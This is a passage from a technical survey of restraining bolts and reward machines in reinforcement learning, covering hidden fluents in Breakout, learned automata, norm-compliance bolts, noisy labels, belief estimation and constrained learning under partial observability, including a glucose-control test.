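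### Breakout: bricks that the agent does not perceive

In Breakout, a player moves a paddle sideways along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each hit removes a brick. The agent received a task reward for each brick it removed. It perceived the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction, but not the bricks. The 2018 paper motivates this with the example of a robotic paddle that would need better sensors to detect the bricks, if it could detect them at all.

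The bolt could detect every brick. It required the agent to finish clearing the columns in order from left to right, but allowed it to hit bricks in later columns early. De Giacomo and colleagues used the same bolt for two agents, one that could only move the paddle and one that could also fire straight up.

Here the agent's current input and action do not determine the fluents. The agent can use an automaton that counts the columns cleared in the right order to tell which columns are finished, but not which bricks remain in the others. If the 4 × 5 wall has five columns of four bricks, each unfinished column can have 2⁴ − 1 = 15 patterns. Before the first column is finished, up to 15⁵ = 759,375 wall patterns are consistent with the same automaton state q.

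The hidden bricks also affect what happens next. Suppose one brick is left in the first column and the ball is flying towards a place in that column. If the remaining brick is there, the ball bounces and the automaton advances. If it is elsewhere in the column, the ball flies on and q stays the same. The agent has the same s and q in both cases, so the independence condition fails. Strictly, Breakout does not fit the formal model of the 2019 paper, in which the agent's own features form a Markov decision process, because the ball's next direction depends on the bricks.

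Both agents still learned to clear the columns in order, so learning can succeed in practice even when the independence condition fails. This is an inference from the rules of the game and the reported results, since De Giacomo and colleagues do not discuss the condition.

The hidden bricks do little harm to an agent that fires. In a simplified version of the game without a ball, the agent can stand under the leftmost unfinished column and fire until q changes, then move on to the next column. If the column has four bricks, the first three hits leave q unchanged and the fourth changes it. The next q therefore depends on how many bricks remain, and so does the value of firing. A varying value misled Q-learning in the two-shelf example, but here firing is the best action however many bricks remain.

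The agent that only moves has a harder task, because it must steer the ball and the bricks influence the ball's path. Several things may have helped it:

- Keeping the ball in play mostly requires the paddle to be where the ball comes down, which the agent can work out from the ball's position and direction.
- The constraint tolerates hits on later columns.
- Sarsa with n = 100 is less exposed to misleading estimates for inputs that look alike.

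The experiments do not show how much each of these contributed.

Breakout is also a milder test than it seems. The project page of WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, a later study that reuses these games, describes Breakout as deterministic. If every game also starts the same way, as the theory assumes, the agent's past actions determine exactly which bricks remain. An agent with complete memory could then always work out the bricks, and its belief support would never contain more than one configuration. Any loss would therefore come from limited memory rather than missing information. The Breakout agents succeeded without remembering the bricks, but no experiment in this group tests an agent that could not work out the fluents even with perfect memory.

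Leaving the bricks out of the agent's observations may even have made learning easier. A 4 × 5 wall has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible brick patterns, so an agent that received the full pattern and learned each input separately would have had far more to learn. The 2018 paper lists a smaller state space as a possible advantage of keeping the two sets of features separate.

### Learning the bolt from another agent

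The experiments so far used hand-written formulas. In *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020) instead derived the automaton from an expert agent's behaviour and used it to restrain a learner with different features and actions from the expert's. Their experiments used Breakout, Sapientino and Minecraft.

First, they chose a formula and let the expert play an easier variant of the game. They recorded only the fluents and labelled each recorded sequence as good or bad according to the formula. An algorithm then built an automaton that accepts all the good sequences and none of the bad ones. This automaton became the bolt for the learner, which played the harder variant. Finally, they checked whether the learner's policy brought the automaton of the original formula to an accepting state.

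| Game | Expert | Learner | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | perceives only the paddle's position; fires at the bricks | also perceives the ball; can only bounce it | clear the columns from left to right |
| Sapientino | moves in four directions | turns and drives | visit red, green and blue in order, with no bad beeps |
| Minecraft | jumps straight to any resource or tool | turns and drives | get iron, get wood, then use the factory |

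Angluin's L*, the algorithm that builds the automaton, normally queries a teacher who knows the target about whether a particular sequence is acceptable and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The expert in this study could do the task but could not describe it, so it could not answer these queries. Instead, the program answered them using the recordings. It answered "no" for any sequence that the recordings labelled as bad and "yes" for every other sequence, and it approved any automaton that agreed with all the recordings.

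The learned automaton may therefore accept sequences that break the original constraint if no bad recording rules them out. In Sapientino, the only good sequence is red, green, blue. If the expert never tried red, blue, green, the automaton could accept that order, and a learner could earn the full reward for it. The final check against the original formula would expose this error. Favorito writes that enough good and bad recordings are crucial for this reason.

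In all three games, the learned automaton was consistent with the task and the learner learned the task. Favorito describes the learners' results as similar to those of 2019 but gives no scores or times. The study therefore shows that the method can work, but not how well or how many recordings it needs.

The fluents relate to the agents' features as before. In Sapientino and Minecraft, they include whether a visit or an action was correct, which depends on the agent's position, its action and what it has already done. WhiteMech lists the robot's coordinates among its features in Sapientino, whereas according to Favorito's thesis the robot cannot see its position on the grid. WhiteMech's version is more plausible, because a robot that received only q would have the same input at every step between two beeps. A deterministic memoryless policy would then repeat one action and could not drive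 to a cell and then beep. WhiteMech also lists a task penalty for beeping on a blank or already visited cell, so part of the pressure to follow the constraint in Sapientino came from the task reward rather than the bolt.

In Breakout, neither agent could observe the bricks, though the learner perceived more than the expert. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying how much an agent perceives while keeping the constraint the same. But the learner also had different actions and played a harder game, so a difference between the two agents would not isolate the effect of the additional features.

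WhiteMech states that the method works in practice only if the expert's actions and the learner's actions are related, though the relation "can be quite loose and can remain unexpressed". The formula describes only fluents, so the learner must be able to produce the same sequence of fluents as the expert. A paddle that bounces a ball can clear the columns in the same order as one that fires, but more slowly. A learner that could not remove bricks would fail however good its sensors were. The remark concerns the learner's control over the fluents, and its information about them is a separate requirement.

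### Bolts for social and legal norms

More recent experiments apply restraining bolts to norms, such as prohibitions with exceptions and duties with deadlines. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, used a game called Travelling Merchant, in which a merchant collects wood and ore while crossing a map and sells them at a market on the other side. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in this version. After 3,000 episodes of training without norms, the merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights the bandits.

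The bolt in this work reads the agent's action and labels such as "at a tree", "under attack" or "the sun is down". The experiments test whether a bolt can express norms and make an agent follow them. Because the labels come from the agent's own state, the results provide no evidence about hidden fluents.

They do show that a bolt can cause trouble when nothing is hidden. Neufeld and colleagues found that the incentive to prolong a run made agents with the original kind of bolt get stuck in cycles. They illustrate this with a small map that has a dangerous area, a rock and a tree. The merchant earns 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells. The norm forbids taking wood from the tree, and the bolt gives r for each step of compliance. The comparison is between three policies:

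- take only the ore and sell it, which is the intended behaviour;
- take the ore and the wood and sell both;
- stay in the dangerous area and keep trying to escape until the damage reaches its maximum after 15 attempts, which costs 50.

With γ = 0.9, they calculate that the first policy beats the second only if r is above 103.1 and beats the third only if r is below 60.0. No reward meets both conditions, which led them to the normative restraining bolt.

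This calculation appears to contain a mistake. It assumes that taking the wood costs the merchant the bolt's reward for one step. But the automaton for a rule that must always hold never leaves its failure state, so by the paper's own definitions the merchant loses the reward on every later step too. With this correction, the first condition becomes

r > (50 + 100γ⁶) / (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵) = 103.1 / 4.69 ≈ 22.0.

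Any r between about 22 and 60 then makes the intended policy the best of the three. The agent still has an incentive to waste time when r is above 60, because the third policy then beats the first. But this example doesn't show that a suitable reward is impossible.

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* treats each norm as a separate objective and calculates the penalties with an algorithm instead of by trial and error. The method guarantees that optimal policies minimise violations, with more important norms taking priority. Because the bolt and the agent's decision process must use the same labelling of states and actions, the guarantee covers only functional dependence and would not apply to the door-sign world. Tulcan's diploma thesis, *Built to Behave* (2026), continues the work on norm compliance.

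### The comparison that is missing

A search found no restraining-bolt experiment that varied how much s reveals about ℓ while holding everything else fixed. The published worlds are all at or near one end of that range, since the fluents follow from the current features and actions in most of them and from the history of actions in Breakout. None of the experiments by De Giacomo and colleagues compares the restrained agent with one that reads the fluents or one that has no automaton state, so they do not measure how much the agent loses when the fluents are hidden, or how much of that loss q recovers.

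The cocktail party could be turned into such an experiment with few changes. Suppose the robot has one beer and one juice and must serve a drink to each of two guests, an adult and a minor. The minor sits on the left with probability c, independently in every episode, and the robot's inputs before the first delivery don't depend on who sits where. By the bound for look-alike situations, the highest satisfaction probability that any policy on the agent's inputs can reach is the larger of c and 1 − c. An agent that reads the fluents could always succeed.

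| Probability that the minor sits on the left (c) | Best policy without the fluents | Best policy with the fluents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed seats, as in the published experiment) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Training agents for the same time at each value of c would show whether they reach these limits and how much longer they need as the seats become less informative. It would also remove the problem with the time limits, because below c = 1 no amount of training produces a policy that always satisfies the constraint.

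## Experiments in which the automaton state must be estimated

In the simulations so far, the bolt read its fluents directly from the simulator's state, without error. In a real house it would depend on cameras and recognition software, which sometimes make errors. A single wrong reading can leave the automaton in the wrong state for the rest of the run.

### How misreadings accumulate

Suppose each reading is wrong with probability 0.01, independently of the others. How often q is still right after 100 steps depends on what the automaton has to remember:

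| Rule | Effect of one wrong reading | Probability that q is right after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The door must never open (and it never does) | q is wrong for good | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 |
| The number of deliveries must be even | q is wrong until the next wrong reading | ½(1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.57 |
| The door must be shut at the end | q is wrong for one step | 0.99 |

Under the first rule, q is more likely wrong than right after 69 steps.

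Misreadings also make the rewards less accurate, because the bolt calculates them from the same readings. With the alcohol rule and evenings of 100 steps, the bolt withholds its reward r on 63% of the evenings when the robot complies. If the robot breaks the rule once, the bolt still gives r with probability 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.004. Complying therefore adds only about 0.36r to the expected reward, instead of r. In the earlier comparison between the robot that serves only juice and the one that also serves wine, r had to exceed 13.3 for the juice robot to do better. With these misreadings, r would have to exceed about 37.

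Increasing the reward r can make up for random errors but not for systematic ones. If the camera consistently mistakes children for adults in a dim corner, the robot earns the full reward for serving them beer there, however large r is.

### An automaton that the agent builds as memory

Much of the work on this problem uses reward machines, which are automata that read true-or-false labels of the world and give rewards on their transitions. The state of the reward machine serves as q. In 2019, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues showed how an agent can build such a machine from its own experience and use it as memory. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), a longer study of the idea, treats this as an optimization problem in which the agent looks for a machine that splits the task into parts, one for each machine state, so that the best memoryless policies for the parts together form an optimal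 policy for the whole task.

In the door-sign world, a memoryless policy on s and q serves the right drink at most 70% of the time. If the robot instead builds its own machine from the labels "sign says minor" and "sign says adult", the machine enters a different state for each sign and is still in that state when the robot reaches the table. A memoryless policy on s and the machine state can then always serve the right drink.

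If the sign is blank, no machine helps, because the robot has nothing to label. The method has this limit in general because, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, the 2019 work considers only labels that are functions of the agent's observations. Such a machine can do the part of q's job that involves remembering observations, but it can't supply information missing from them.

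On three partially observable tasks, *Learning Reward Machines* reports significantly better results than A3C, PPO and ACER, three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers the machine from an expert's behaviour. The observer sees only part of the expert's optimal policy and has no access to the rewards or the machine's state. In the three-cell task, for example, an expert who goes left from M the first time and right the second time must be keeping track of something, and an observer can work out that it is the visit to A.

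A learned automaton can also leave out part of the task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must fetch coffee and then go to the office, where the only route to the office passes the coffee machine. Every successful run ends in the office, so a learner that prefers small automata omits the coffee step. The resulting automaton fits every training run, but only because of the building's layout. If someone opened a second door to the office, the automaton would accept runs without coffee.

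### A probability for each automaton state

Instead of committing to one value of q, an agent with uncertain labels can keep a probability for every automaton state, called a belief. Let P(ℓ′) be the probability that the new fluents are ℓ′, according to the sensors. The simplest update is

b′(q′) = Σ b(q) · P(ℓ′), summed over all q and ℓ′ for which the automaton moves from q to q′.

One way to estimate the automaton state treats the label at each step as an independent event. Li and colleagues showed that the resulting belief can drift far from the true state.

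Parac and colleagues work through an example in a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor for coffee is right 99% of the time. When it reports coffee, the probability that the agent really is at a machine is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

The agent's belief that it has collected coffee is this low because few cells have a machine, which makes false alarms about half as common as correct reports. If the agent then walks into a wall twice, it stays where it is and gets the same report each time, and the update raises its belief to 0.88 and then to 0.96.

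The rule has calculated the probability that at least one of three separate events was real. But there is only one fact here, whether this cell has a machine. The right answer depends on how the sensor errs, and Bayes' rule gives it for the two simplest cases:

| Reports of coffee in the same cell | Independent updating | Right answer if the sensor repeats its error in the same cell | Right answer if each reading errs independently |
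|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.65 | over 0.999 |

So the rule can be overconfident or underconfident. It also cannot lower the probability of "has coffee" after contrary evidence. If the second reading reports no coffee and the errors are independent, the two readings cancel out and the probability should return to 2/108, or about 0.02. The rule leaves it at 0.65 because the automaton has no transition from "has coffee" back to "no coffee yet". Li and colleagues use a similar case to prove that in some partially observable worlds, no set of label probabilities makes this rule produce the correct belief.

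To fix this, they estimate the automaton state q directly. They train a recurrent neural network on recorded runs, labeled with the true state at each step, to output a probability for every state given the whole history. With enough data, the network can in principle learn that repeated readings of the same thing are not new evidence.

### Four worlds with an oracle for comparison

Li and colleagues compared five kinds of agent. The first used the most likely label at each step and kept a single guess of q. The second used independent updating, and the third used the learned estimate. The fourth was a memory-only agent, which in most worlds was a recurrent network without the reward machine. The fifth, the oracle, received the true fluents and could therefore compute the true q. All five received the true rewards during training.

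In three of the four worlds, the estimators were neural networks trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with correct labels. In the fourth, a small grid called Gold Mining, the researchers wrote the probabilities by hand. The robot must dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. In Traffic Light, a vehicle with only a forward-facing camera must collect a package and return without running a red light. In Kitchen, a cleaning robot must leave the house with three chores done, but cannot tell which are already done until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car must touch the pillar whose colour an instruction names.

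The agent with the learned estimate came close to the oracle in all four worlds, both in its final reward and in how quickly it learned. The memory-only agent made little progress in any of them. Li and colleagues present these results as learning curves averaged over eight runs and give no table of scores. The behaviour of the other two agents varied:

| World | Single guess of q | Independent updating | Learned estimate |
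|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | digs up pyrite that it takes for gold, then goes to the depot | digs in the same cells again and again | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | often reverses through the red light | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | learns an effective policy | learns an effective policy | learns an effective policy |

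The agent that reverses through the red light cannot see the light's colour while reversing. The light is red less than half the time, so the agent's best single guess is always that it has committed no violation, and its estimate of q never shows one. A designer who checked the agent by reading this estimate would find no violations.

The robot in Kitchen makes the coffee mistake on a larger scale. Each chore has probability ⅓ of being done at the start, but with independent updating the robot counts every step in the foyer as a new chance that it is done. After ten steps, the robot's belief that all three chores are done is (1 − (⅔)¹⁰)³ ≈ 0.95, while the true probability is 1/27, or about 0.04.

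The single-guess agent's success in Kitchen is accidental satisfaction, because it depends on how often the chores start out done. The designers happened to make each chore more likely to start undone than done, so the agent guesses "not done" for all of them and enters the kitchen. If two thirds of the chores started out done, the same method would guess that the kitchen was already clean.

In Colour Matching, only the learned estimate was accurate on runs of random behaviour, but all three methods led to good policies. The labels are uncertain mainly when the agent is near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and the agent can avoid this by driving closer.

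Training the network to estimate q requires the true q, and the network works for only one automaton, so a new rule needs a new network. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn from. If the rule is a prohibition, these are likely to include the violations, which matter most.

### Learning the automaton from noisy labels

By 2026, Parac and colleagues had a method that needs neither a given automaton nor correct labels. It does need a reliable signal of how each run ended, whether in success, in failure or in neither, which they suggest a human supervisor could provide. The method, Prob-IRM, goes as follows:

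1. The agent acts and records the probability of each fluent at each step.
2. For every recorded run, the program draws ten definite versions, deciding at random whether each fluent was true according to its probability.
3. A program that learns logical rules searches for an automaton that is simple and classifies most of these versions correctly. Misclassifying a version costs more the more often it was drawn.
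4. The agent continues to learn with a belief over the states of the new automaton, using the independent updating described above.
5. If the belief at the end of the runs disagrees too much with how they really ended, the program looks for a better automaton.

Parac and colleagues tested this in OfficeWorld, the grid with the coffee machines, and in WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. They set the probability that a detection is correct, which they call the sensor confidence, to 1, 0.9 or 0.8. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy, except in the task with coffee and mail, where two sensors were noisy.

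| Task | Prob-IRM | Automaton learned as if the labels were correct | Recurrent network without an automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | solved at all noise levels | good only without noise | never reaches the goal consistently |
| Coffee and mail, then office | solved at all noise levels | good only without noise | fails |
| Four places in order | solved at 1 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | good only without noise | fails |
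| Three balls in order | solved at all noise levels | good only without noise | learns much more slowly |
| Three balls, partly in order | solved at all noise levels | good only without noise | solved, but more slowly |
| Four balls in order | solved at all noise levels | fails even without noise | makes no progress |

These results are also learning curves. The closest thing to an upper limit is an agent with the correct handwritten automaton. Prob-IRM mostly matched that agent but took longer to learn. However, the agent with the handwritten automaton receives the same noisy labels and keeps a belief about q, so it has the true q only when the sensor confidence is 1. At lower confidence, the comparison measures how much an agent loses by having to learn the automaton, but not how much it loses by not knowing q.

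With a confidence of 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, somewhat worse on four and far worse on five. If each detection is real with probability 0.8, all the detections are real about half the time in a three-place sequence and only a third of the time in a five-place one, so the program has few clean examples of success to learn from.

When Parac and colleagues made all the sensors noisy in the simplest task, Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the correct automaton. That automaton can jump from the start straight to success if the sensors report coffee and office at the same step. With noisy sensors, this jump has a small probability at every step, so the agent's belief that it has succeeded keeps growing. An episode ends once the belief in a final state reaches 0.5, so runs could end before the agent had done anything. If the jump had a probability of 0.01 at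 each step, the episode would end after 69 steps. The learned automaton made the jump less likely, which shows that an automaton that is correct for perfect readings is not always the best one for noisy readings.

In another test, simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the artificial noise. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of events detected and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.94 for the coffee machine, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the cells that the agent must not enter. Both Prob-IRM and the agent with the handwritten automaton learned suboptimal policies.

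A cruder way to handle uncertain labels is to count a fluent as true whenever its probability is above a threshold. With a sensor confidence of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but with a threshold of 0.9 the program rejected every detection and learned nothing. Prob-IRM avoids choosing a threshold, but it lacks a guarantee that an earlier method had for correct labels. Because it may ignore some examples, it could in theory alternate between two automata forever. Parac and colleagues construct such a case and consider it unlikely in practice.

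### Learning to read the fluents

All these methods start from sensors that already produce labels. Symbol grounding means working out from raw input, such as an image, whether a fluent is true. Cipollone (2020), in the master's thesis *Symbol Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning agents for non-Markovian rewards*, learned fluents for restraining bolts from the screens of the Atari games Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

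The method needs no labelled images. The designer names the fluents and writes LDLf formulas that their values over time must always satisfy. A neural network compresses the relevant part of the screen into a small set of features. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, then searches for true-or-false functions of these features whose values over recorded games satisfy the formulas.

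A formula can stand in for labels. For example, the fluent "the left column is clear" in Breakout starts each game false and, once true, stays true. This pattern rules out any function that flickers as the ball passes, but not "the right column is clear", which has the same pattern, so the designer also has to point the method at the relevant part of the screen. In general, the formulas cannot distinguish between two functions that behave alike over time.

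The thesis also reports that a deep learning agent with a restraining bolt needed little manual help to get through the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard game for reinforcement learning.

Today a designer could ask a general vision model. Li and colleagues tried this in Traffic Light with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without training it for the task, they gave it pictures of the grid and asked for the colour of the vehicle's cell. On 100 test runs, the estimates of q based on its answers were nearly as accurate as those based on a network trained on correct labels, and much better than those based on an untrained network. They did not train an agent with these estimates.

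The picture shows the light's colour only when the vehicle enters the intersection forwards, so no model can read the colour when the vehicle reverses, although a newer one might misread fewer of the other pictures. Grounding can replace a missing label only when the input contains the information. This condition holds for all the fluents in Cipollone's thesis, which one can determine from a single screen.

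### Late and unsynchronised fluents

Even correct readings cause errors if they arrive at the wrong time. Suppose the bolt's scale recognises a drink one step after the camera recognises the guest, and the automaton combines whatever arrives at the same step:

| What the robot does | *alcohol*, one step late | *minor*, on time | What the automaton records |
|---|---|---|---|
| wine to an adult, then juice to a child | false, true | false, true | a violation that did not happen |
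| beer to a child, then juice to an adult | false, true | true, false | no violation |

Both readings are correct in both cases, but the bolt penalises the compliant robot and rewards the other one. The simulations of restraining bolts avoided this problem by assuming simultaneous observations.

A delay in q itself can matter just as much. Under the greeting rule, the robot must know that it has greeted a minor before it hands over the next drink. If q arrives one step late, the robot may already have served the beer. It can learn to wait out a constant, known delay after each greeting, but not a delay that varies without limit.

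The sampling rate also changes what a formula means. If the bolt reads its sensors ten times a second, "next" means a tenth of a second later, and designers would want almost no rules about that interval. Favorito proposes a clock, a function that takes the history of fluents and returns true when the bolt should process the latest reading. The designer could write the clock as a temporal formula too. For the party, it could tick only when the robot hands something over, so "next" would mean the next hand-over.

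Favorito leaves the clock to future work and reports no experiment with it. The clock would solve the problem of sampling rates, but the scale in the example above would still register the drink too late. The clock also depends on the fluents, so if the bolt misses a hand-over, the automaton skips a step.

### What the agent's history can reveal

Li and colleagues prove two theorems that limit what any estimate of q can achieve. Since an estimator computes its output from the agent's history, a better estimator doesn't change how well the best history-based policy can perform. It only makes that policy easier to learn.

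The other theorem agrees with the earlier results about q. Receiving the true fluents can help an agent that perceives only part of the world's state, but not one that perceives all of it.

A noisy sensor falls between these cases, because its readings become part of the history. In the blank door sign example, 30% of guests are minors. Suppose the robot also has a sensor that correctly classifies each guest as a minor or an adult with probability a. By the formula for clues in the section on impossible constraints, the best policy serves the right drink with probability a or 0.7, whichever is larger. A sensor that is right 65% of the time therefore doesn't help this robot, since always serving beer is right 70% of the time.

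Three readings with a = 0.8 raise the probability to about 0.9 if their errors are independent. If all three readings come from the same photograph and are always identical, the probability stays at 0.8.

The learned estimates came close to the oracle because, in each of the four worlds, the agent could find out what it needed or avoid situations in which it could not. The gold was always in the same cells, the vehicle could face the light, the cleaning robot could enter the kitchen, and the car could approach the pillar. None of these worlds resembles the example of the door that opens silently at a knock, where the agent's history never shows whether the door is open, so no estimator can match the true q.

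## Studies of constrained learning when the cause of a violation is hidden

A restrained agent receives the automaton state both while it learns and when it acts. In most other work on constrained learning, the agent receives only a cost, a number that indicates during training that a constraint has been violated. The agent may not perceive what caused the cost, and it usually stops receiving the cost after training. Researchers have tried to compensate with a window of past observations, learned predictions of risk, and additional sensors available only during training.

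### A limit on expected cost

These studies add a cost c for each step and a limit d to the usual decision process. The agent must maximise its expected reward while keeping the expected total cost, E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …], at or below d. Unlike a temporal constraint, this limit does not specify the order of events. It also applies to an average over runs, so a limit of 2 permits a policy that costs 200 on one run in a hundred and nothing on the others. However, an automaton can supply the cost, for example 1 when it first enters a failure state and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the expected cost of a prohibition is then the probability of violating it, and a limit of 0.05 permits violations on 5% of runs. Discounting weakens this link, because with γ = 0.9 a violation 22 steps into a run adds only about 0.1 to the total.

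If each bad step has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, the expected cost is the average number of bad steps per run. The probability of at least one bad step can't exceed that average, so a limit of 0.2 means that at most 20% of runs contain a bad step. With a limit of 2, every run could contain one.

Many learning methods turn the limit into a penalty weight, λ. The agent learns from the reward r − λc, and λ rises while the expected value of c is above the limit and falls while it is below. This automates a choice that the designer of a restraining bolt makes by hand. The robot that serves only juice and the one that also serves wine earn the same expected reward, after the penalty, at λ ≈ 13.3, the value that the bolt's reward had to exceed. The robot that also serves wine breaks the alcohol rule on 30% of evenings. With a limit of 0.1 on the violation probability, the best combination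 of the two therefore uses that robot's policy on one evening in three and makes 9.3 deliveries on average.

### A window of recent observations

Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, studied policies that choose each action based on the last l + 1 observations and the l actions between them. With l = 0, the policy is memoryless.

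A window can replace the full history only if old observations stop mattering. Zaccaria and colleagues therefore assume that the effect of the past fades at a steady rate. Take any two histories and the beliefs about the hidden state that follow from them. If the agent now takes the same action and receives the same observation in both cases, the distance between the two beliefs must shrink at least by the factor 1 − κ, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, modelling the window as if it were the full state changes the expected cost of any window policy by at most

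δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)².

Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the penalty weight λ. After K rounds, they can bound how far the average cost exceeds the limit and how far the average reward falls short of that of the best policy that uses the full history. Part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The part from δ(l) remains however long the agent trains, and only a longer window or a stricter limit during training reduces its effect on the cost.

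The guarantee covers the average of the K policies the algorithm produces, not the last one or any other single policy. By contrast, Carr and colleagues require every policy during training to satisfy the constraint, and their shields enforce this using a list of possible transitions.

The experiments use γ = 0.9, so δ(l) equals 200(1 − κ)ˡ. The expected cost cannot exceed 10, so for l = 4 the bound gives no information unless κ is above about 0.53. Zaccaria and colleagues did not calculate κ for their test world.

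The assumption also excludes many lasting hidden properties. In the door-sign world, the histories "sign says minor" and "sign says adult" lead to opposite beliefs about the guest, each held with certainty, and these beliefs stay equally far apart no matter how many steps follow. A window with l = 1 still works there because the door is one step from the table. If they were ten steps apart, the window would have to cover ten steps, but one extra bit in the automaton state would be enough at any distance.

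The test world is a grid of 7 × 7 cells. The agent starts at the middle of the left edge and must reach a goal on the opposite side. It receives one of five observations (safe, edge, near a hazard, unsafe or goal) but never its position. Each observation is correct with probability 0.92, and a move goes in a random direction with probability 0.3. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. The limit on the expected discounted cost is 0.692, roughly the discounted cost of one unsafe step three or four moves into the run.

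The table gives the results after 10,000 rounds, with two reference policies that Zaccaria and colleagues computed from a full model of the grid. The number of possible windows follows from the five observations and four actions.

| Policy input | Possible full windows | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| current observation (l = 0) | 5 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| l = 1 | 100 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
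| l = 2 | 2,000 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| l = 3 | 40,000 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| l = 4 | 800,000 | 3.329 | 0.237 |
| belief from the full history (approximate optimum) | – | 3.426 | none |
| true position (exact optimum) | – | 4.162 | none |

The memoryless policies have a constraint cost of about twice the limit. Policies that use the last four actions still exceed the limit by about a third, and each additional step of memory multiplies the number of windows by 20.

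A policy that uses the full history meets the limit, so missing information does not explain the remaining violations. Because the position is hidden, this policy takes a more cautious route near the edge of the grid and earns a lower reward. The violations must come from the short windows and from unfinished optimisation, since the reported costs are averages over all 10,000 policies, starting with one that moves at random. In a separate test with l = 3, training with a stricter limit lowered both the cost and the reward, as the theory predicts.

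The main experiments also made learning easier than it would be in practice, because a program calculated each policy's value exactly from the model and no agent had to estimate it by acting. When Zaccaria and colleagues used estimates from sampled runs instead, the reward and the cost were generally further from their targets.

### Predicting the risk of each action

An agent can also learn directly how dangerous each action is. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, trained a predictor that takes a summary of recent observations and actions, together with a candidate action a, and outputs a risk ρ(a) between 0 and 1 of a violation in the near future. The cost signal provides the training labels. Several value estimators, five by default, rate each action too, and the controller combines the highest rating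 Q⁺ with the lowest rating Q⁻:

Q(a) = (1 − ρ(a)) · Q⁺(a) + ρ(a) · Q⁻(a).

It then takes the action with the highest Q among those whose risk is at most a threshold (0.25 in the glucose experiments). If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest risk.

For the blank door sign under the plain alcohol rule, this method predicts a risk of 0.3 for beer and 0 for juice, so the robot serves juice. If the robot must instead serve each guest the right drink, the predicted risks are 0.3 for beer and 0.7 for juice. Both are above the threshold, so the robot falls back on beer and fails with 30% of guests, the lowest failure rate that the bound for look-alike situations allows.

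A risk threshold applied to each action separately does not limit the risk of a whole run. Ten decisions with an independent risk of 0.2 each would all pass the filter, but the probability of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Liu and colleagues prove that their controller steps in when an action is too risky, but they assume that with enough data the risk predicted from the window approaches the true risk given the full history. Data alone cannot ensure this. If the readable door sign lay outside the window, the predicted risk of beer would settle at 0.3, while the risk given the full history would be 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a risk signal cannot in general replace a full belief.

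Their first test used a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. The controller chose an insulin dose every three minutes, using the glucose reading, its recent trend, the previous dose and an estimate of the insulin still active. It had no data on meals or how quickly the body absorbed them. It trained for 30 days on each of ten virtual patients and then ran for 14 more days. The table gives the share of time that glucose was too low (below 70 mg/dL) or within range (70 to 180 mg/dL).

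| Controller | Adults, too low | Adults, in range | Adolescents, too low | Adolescents, in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical feedback controller (PID) | 9.7% | 80.4% | 20.3% | 66.6% |
| PPO, without a safety constraint | 2.2% | 77.3% | 13.8% | 65.7% |
| Safe-PPO | 1.9% | 76.0% | 13.3% | 66.3% |
| Belief-space planner | 11.6% | 74.4% | 10.0% | 56.9% |
| Risk gating | 4.2% | 82.0% | 11.2% | 71.6% |

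Risk gating kept glucose in range longest for both adults and adolescents, and it ran about nine times faster than the planner that maintains a belief. But the average adult still spent about 14 of the 336 hours with glucose too low, and the average adolescent about 38. Plain PPO did better for adults on this measure, which is the one closest to a prohibition. Results varied more between patients than between most methods.

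It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the risk predictor, because a rule-based teacher controlled the early training and a hard-coded safety rule withheld insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling. In addition, the virtual patients ate at about the same four times every day, so the test does not show what happens after a late or missed meal.

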